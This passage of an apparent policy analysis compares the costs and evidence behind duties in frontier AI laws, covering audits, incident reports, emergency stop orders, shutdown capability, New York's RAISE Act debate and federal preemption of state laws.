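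The bill's requirements also overlap. A very large developer would have to buy both a yearly compliance audit and six-monthly reviews, and the summary of each review must include a finding on whether the developer followed its framework. Suppose the audit costs $4 million, and the reviewer could check compliance just as thoroughly for an extra $500,000. The separate audit would then waste $3.5 million a year. Letting the reviewer's finding count as the audit would avoid this waste.

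### Stopping a dangerous model

The commerce secretary's emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could stop a model's development or internal use as well as its release. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would need a judge's approval first.

No one has used either power, so neither has a record to judge. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading laboratories have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, the kind of harm that Anthropic's draft is meant to prevent. A power to act before such a disaster can be necessary even if none has happened yet.

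A voluntary scheme would be cheaper, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the federal government's voluntary risk assessments carry no real legal penalty, so a company's only incentive to follow through is its reputation.

However, the government has also applied pressure through export controls, which it used in 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Fable model. The model later became available again. The Cato Institute (2026) called the supposedly voluntary system "a licensing system in disguise". It objected that officials relied on verbal evidence and released no report of an expert evaluation, and that the industry couldn't have expected them to use export controls.

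That strong criticism of improvised restrictions partly supports a written power with rules attached. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to give written reasons and tell Congress within three days. But they could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign rival. The bill also requires a technical assessment for a final order only if the secretary has published methods for such assessments, so a secretary who never published any could skip this step.

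A provisional order could last 45 days, and during that time a court could hear only constitutional objections. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day. A 45-day suspension would cost $450 million in revenue, so it would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 4.5 percent chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster. If the order expired after seven days unless a judge extended it, a false alarm would cost $70 million and the required chance would fall to 0.7 percent. The shorter order would protect people just as well if judges could decide such cases within a week, though they might need longer to understand some of the technical evidence.

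### The duties Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 included most of the duties described so far. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models promptly and to submit a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior executive.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, so it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do.

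Those objections are mostly about which models the bill covered, and they give little indication of which duties were too expensive. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also begins with a training-compute threshold and so also fails to cover small models. His two decisions are still consistent, because SB 53 has no shutdown, audit or certification duty, so covering a large model that turns out to be harmless costs less.

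The shutdown duty is meant for a model that is causing damage while running on its developer's computers. OpenAI stopped training runs in 2026, so developers can evidently do this, and requiring them to keep that ability would add little burden. The duty helps only if developers notice the problem, and OpenAI hadn't used its monitoring tools in the July test. It also can't stop copies that other people have downloaded, so SB 1047 covered only models under the developer's control. The later federal AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

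The certification duty is harder to defend, because SB 1047 also required a yearly outside audit. Having to sign might make an executive read the audit more carefully, but her signature gives officials little information that the audit doesn't. In a law without audits, a signed statement could make somebody responsible for the company's claims with little extra work.

### The verdicts

In the table, a duty passes if there is a plausible account of how it reduces a serious harm, its cost is modest, and no cheaper rule would clearly do the same. This standard is lower than proof that the benefits exceed the costs, which nobody has for any of these duties.

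| Duty | Evidence that it works | Cheaper rule or overlap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Outsiders noticed when a company weakened its policy | One document could serve every government | Passes, if the law sets minimum contents |
| Report serious incidents | Little direct evidence, and unclear definitions have undermined the EU's duty | One report could go to every government | The first report passes, but extra forms are usually excessive |
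| Protect whistleblowers | Indirect, from Boeing | Employment law leaves gaps | Passes |
| Yearly compliance audit | A pilot outside review found weaknesses | Overlaps with the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reviews | Probably passes once, but a second audit is excessive |
| Six-monthly review of adequacy | None yet, and no agreed standard | Unknown | No verdict |
| Government power to stop a model | None yet | A shorter order with early court review | No verdict on the power, but 45 days without full court review looks excessive |
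| Ability to shut a model down | Developers have stopped their own training runs | Could be part of the safety framework | Probably passes for models the developer runs |
| Yearly signed certification | None | Repeats the audit | Excessive alongside an audit, otherwise no verdict |

The two duties that could cost the most, the adequacy review and the emergency power, have the least evidence to support them. A legislature could reasonably adopt them as insurance against a disaster or wait, but it can't claim that the evidence settled the matter.

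### Colorado and the European delay

Colorado's AI Act addressed discrimination rather than catastrophes, and it applied to many more organizations. Employers, lenders and others that used AI for important decisions had to assess its impact, run a risk management program and notify the people affected.

The most obvious waste would have been repeated assessments of the same software. If 1,000 employers used the same hiring software and each spent $5,000 assessing it, they would spend $5 million. If the software's maker tested it once for $200,000 and each employer spent $500 checking it against its own applicants, the total would be $700,000. The employers' own checks would still matter, since a program that treats applicants fairly in one town can treat them unfairly in another.

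Colorado could have made that change and kept the testing, but the replacement it passed in May 2026 relies mainly on notices. A rejected applicant learns from a notice that software was involved, but she can't tell from her own rejection whether the software turns away qualified people from her neighborhood. Because the original act never took effect, nobody learned which of its duties were expensive or which worked.

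The EU's digital omnibus postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. That is a good reason to wait, because companies that have to guess what a duty means may pay for the wrong work. But it isn't a reason to drop the duties, and people go without their protection in the meantime. The delay doesn't cover the duties for developers of frontier models, who can meet many of them without a finished technical standard.

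### The argument over New York's law

Critics of frontier laws also tend to criticize them as a whole. In a 2025 Lawfare article, the law professor Kevin Frazier objected to the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had just passed. He argued that the fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general might not have the staff to enforce the act well, that words such as "unreasonable" were vague, and that there might not be enough independent auditors. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had made similar objections to SB 1047, and also worried that one state's attitude to risk might not represent the country's.

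Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, replied that the critics were mostly right about these flaws, but that the flaws didn't justify opposing the bill. All laws use some vague words, and all regulators have limited staff. The RAISE Act covered only companies that spent at least $100 million on training, let them choose their own safeguards, barred private lawsuits and capped the fines. Salib thought rejecting such a bill made sense only if the critics could describe a better one and had reason to expect Congress to pass it.

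He is right that an objection that applies to every law is a poor reason to reject a particular one. But two of Frazier's points are more useful when applied to individual duties. The vague wording was a problem for the duty to prevent "unreasonable" risks, because a developer couldn't know beforehand whether it had done enough, but it hardly affected the duty to publish a safety plan. New York has since rewritten the act along the lines of California's, which relies mainly on disclosure.

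The shortage of auditors is also a good objection to an audit duty that starts too soon. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by delaying the adequacy reviews until a year after the government licenses a reviewer that can take on clients, and by requiring federal auditors to report on the market every year.

Salib also predicted that other states would copy a well-written law instead of inventing incompatible ones. So far that looks right, since California, New York and Illinois use the same main triggers. He was too pessimistic about Congress taking up the subject, because House members introduced the FRONTIER Act 13 months after his article, though Congress still hasn't passed it. His argument is about the first state law, and he acknowledged that the second, third or fourth might create inconsistent rules.

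### When several governments require the same thing

CCIA thinks the problem already exists. Schruers warned that states could define AI products differently and that some services might withdraw from states where complying becomes too hard. In May 2026 the group asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, because it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment" (Broadband Breakfast), but he signed it.

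Duplicate rules are currently a bigger problem for frontier developers than conflicting ones. A company can meet both a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours, but it still has to fill in both forms.

Suppose each extra incident form takes 40 hours to complete at $150 an hour. If five governments had separate forms, the four extra ones would cost a developer $24,000 per incident, which is a small waste. If each of the five also required its own $4 million audit of the same safety framework, the developer would pay $20 million instead of $4 million. The first audit may well be justified, but the other four would add nothing unless they checked something new.

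Congress could remove the repetition by overriding the state laws, and whether to do so has become the main dispute over the federal bills. Readers of the June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, disagreed about which state laws its three-year freeze covered. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the freeze could override all three state frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois's would survive.

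In a letter that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" against state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Their worry is reasonable, because a company could sue over any state law that arguably touched development, and the state would have to defend the law even if the company was wrong. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall as written.

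The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers a narrower range of subjects but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Whistleblower protection isn't on that list, so California could probably keep its own. The word "new" is unclear, since SB 53 was already in force when the sponsors introduced the bill. It could mean that existing state duties survive, or that states can't add anything to the federal ones.

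On November 19, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, released a summary of a rewritten version with "floor preemption", which means the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, the new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. She had not yet released the full text.

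A floor would address the state legislators' main fear, because a state could still respond to a danger Congress had missed. Alan Butler of EPIC, the civil liberties group, told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less reason to add their own. But a floor could keep much of the repetition that CCIA complains about. For example, a state might use the federal incident form and add one useful question. If courts then treated its whole reporting law as more protective, the developer would have to file two complete reports that differ by only that question.

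The comparison would work better duty by duty. The state could receive the federal report and ask developers only for the additional information it requires. The FRONTIER Act already provides for the first step, since state attorneys general could sign up to receive the incident reports that developers send to the Commerce Department. California's SB 53 comes close to providing for the second, since it lets the state's emergency officials accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.
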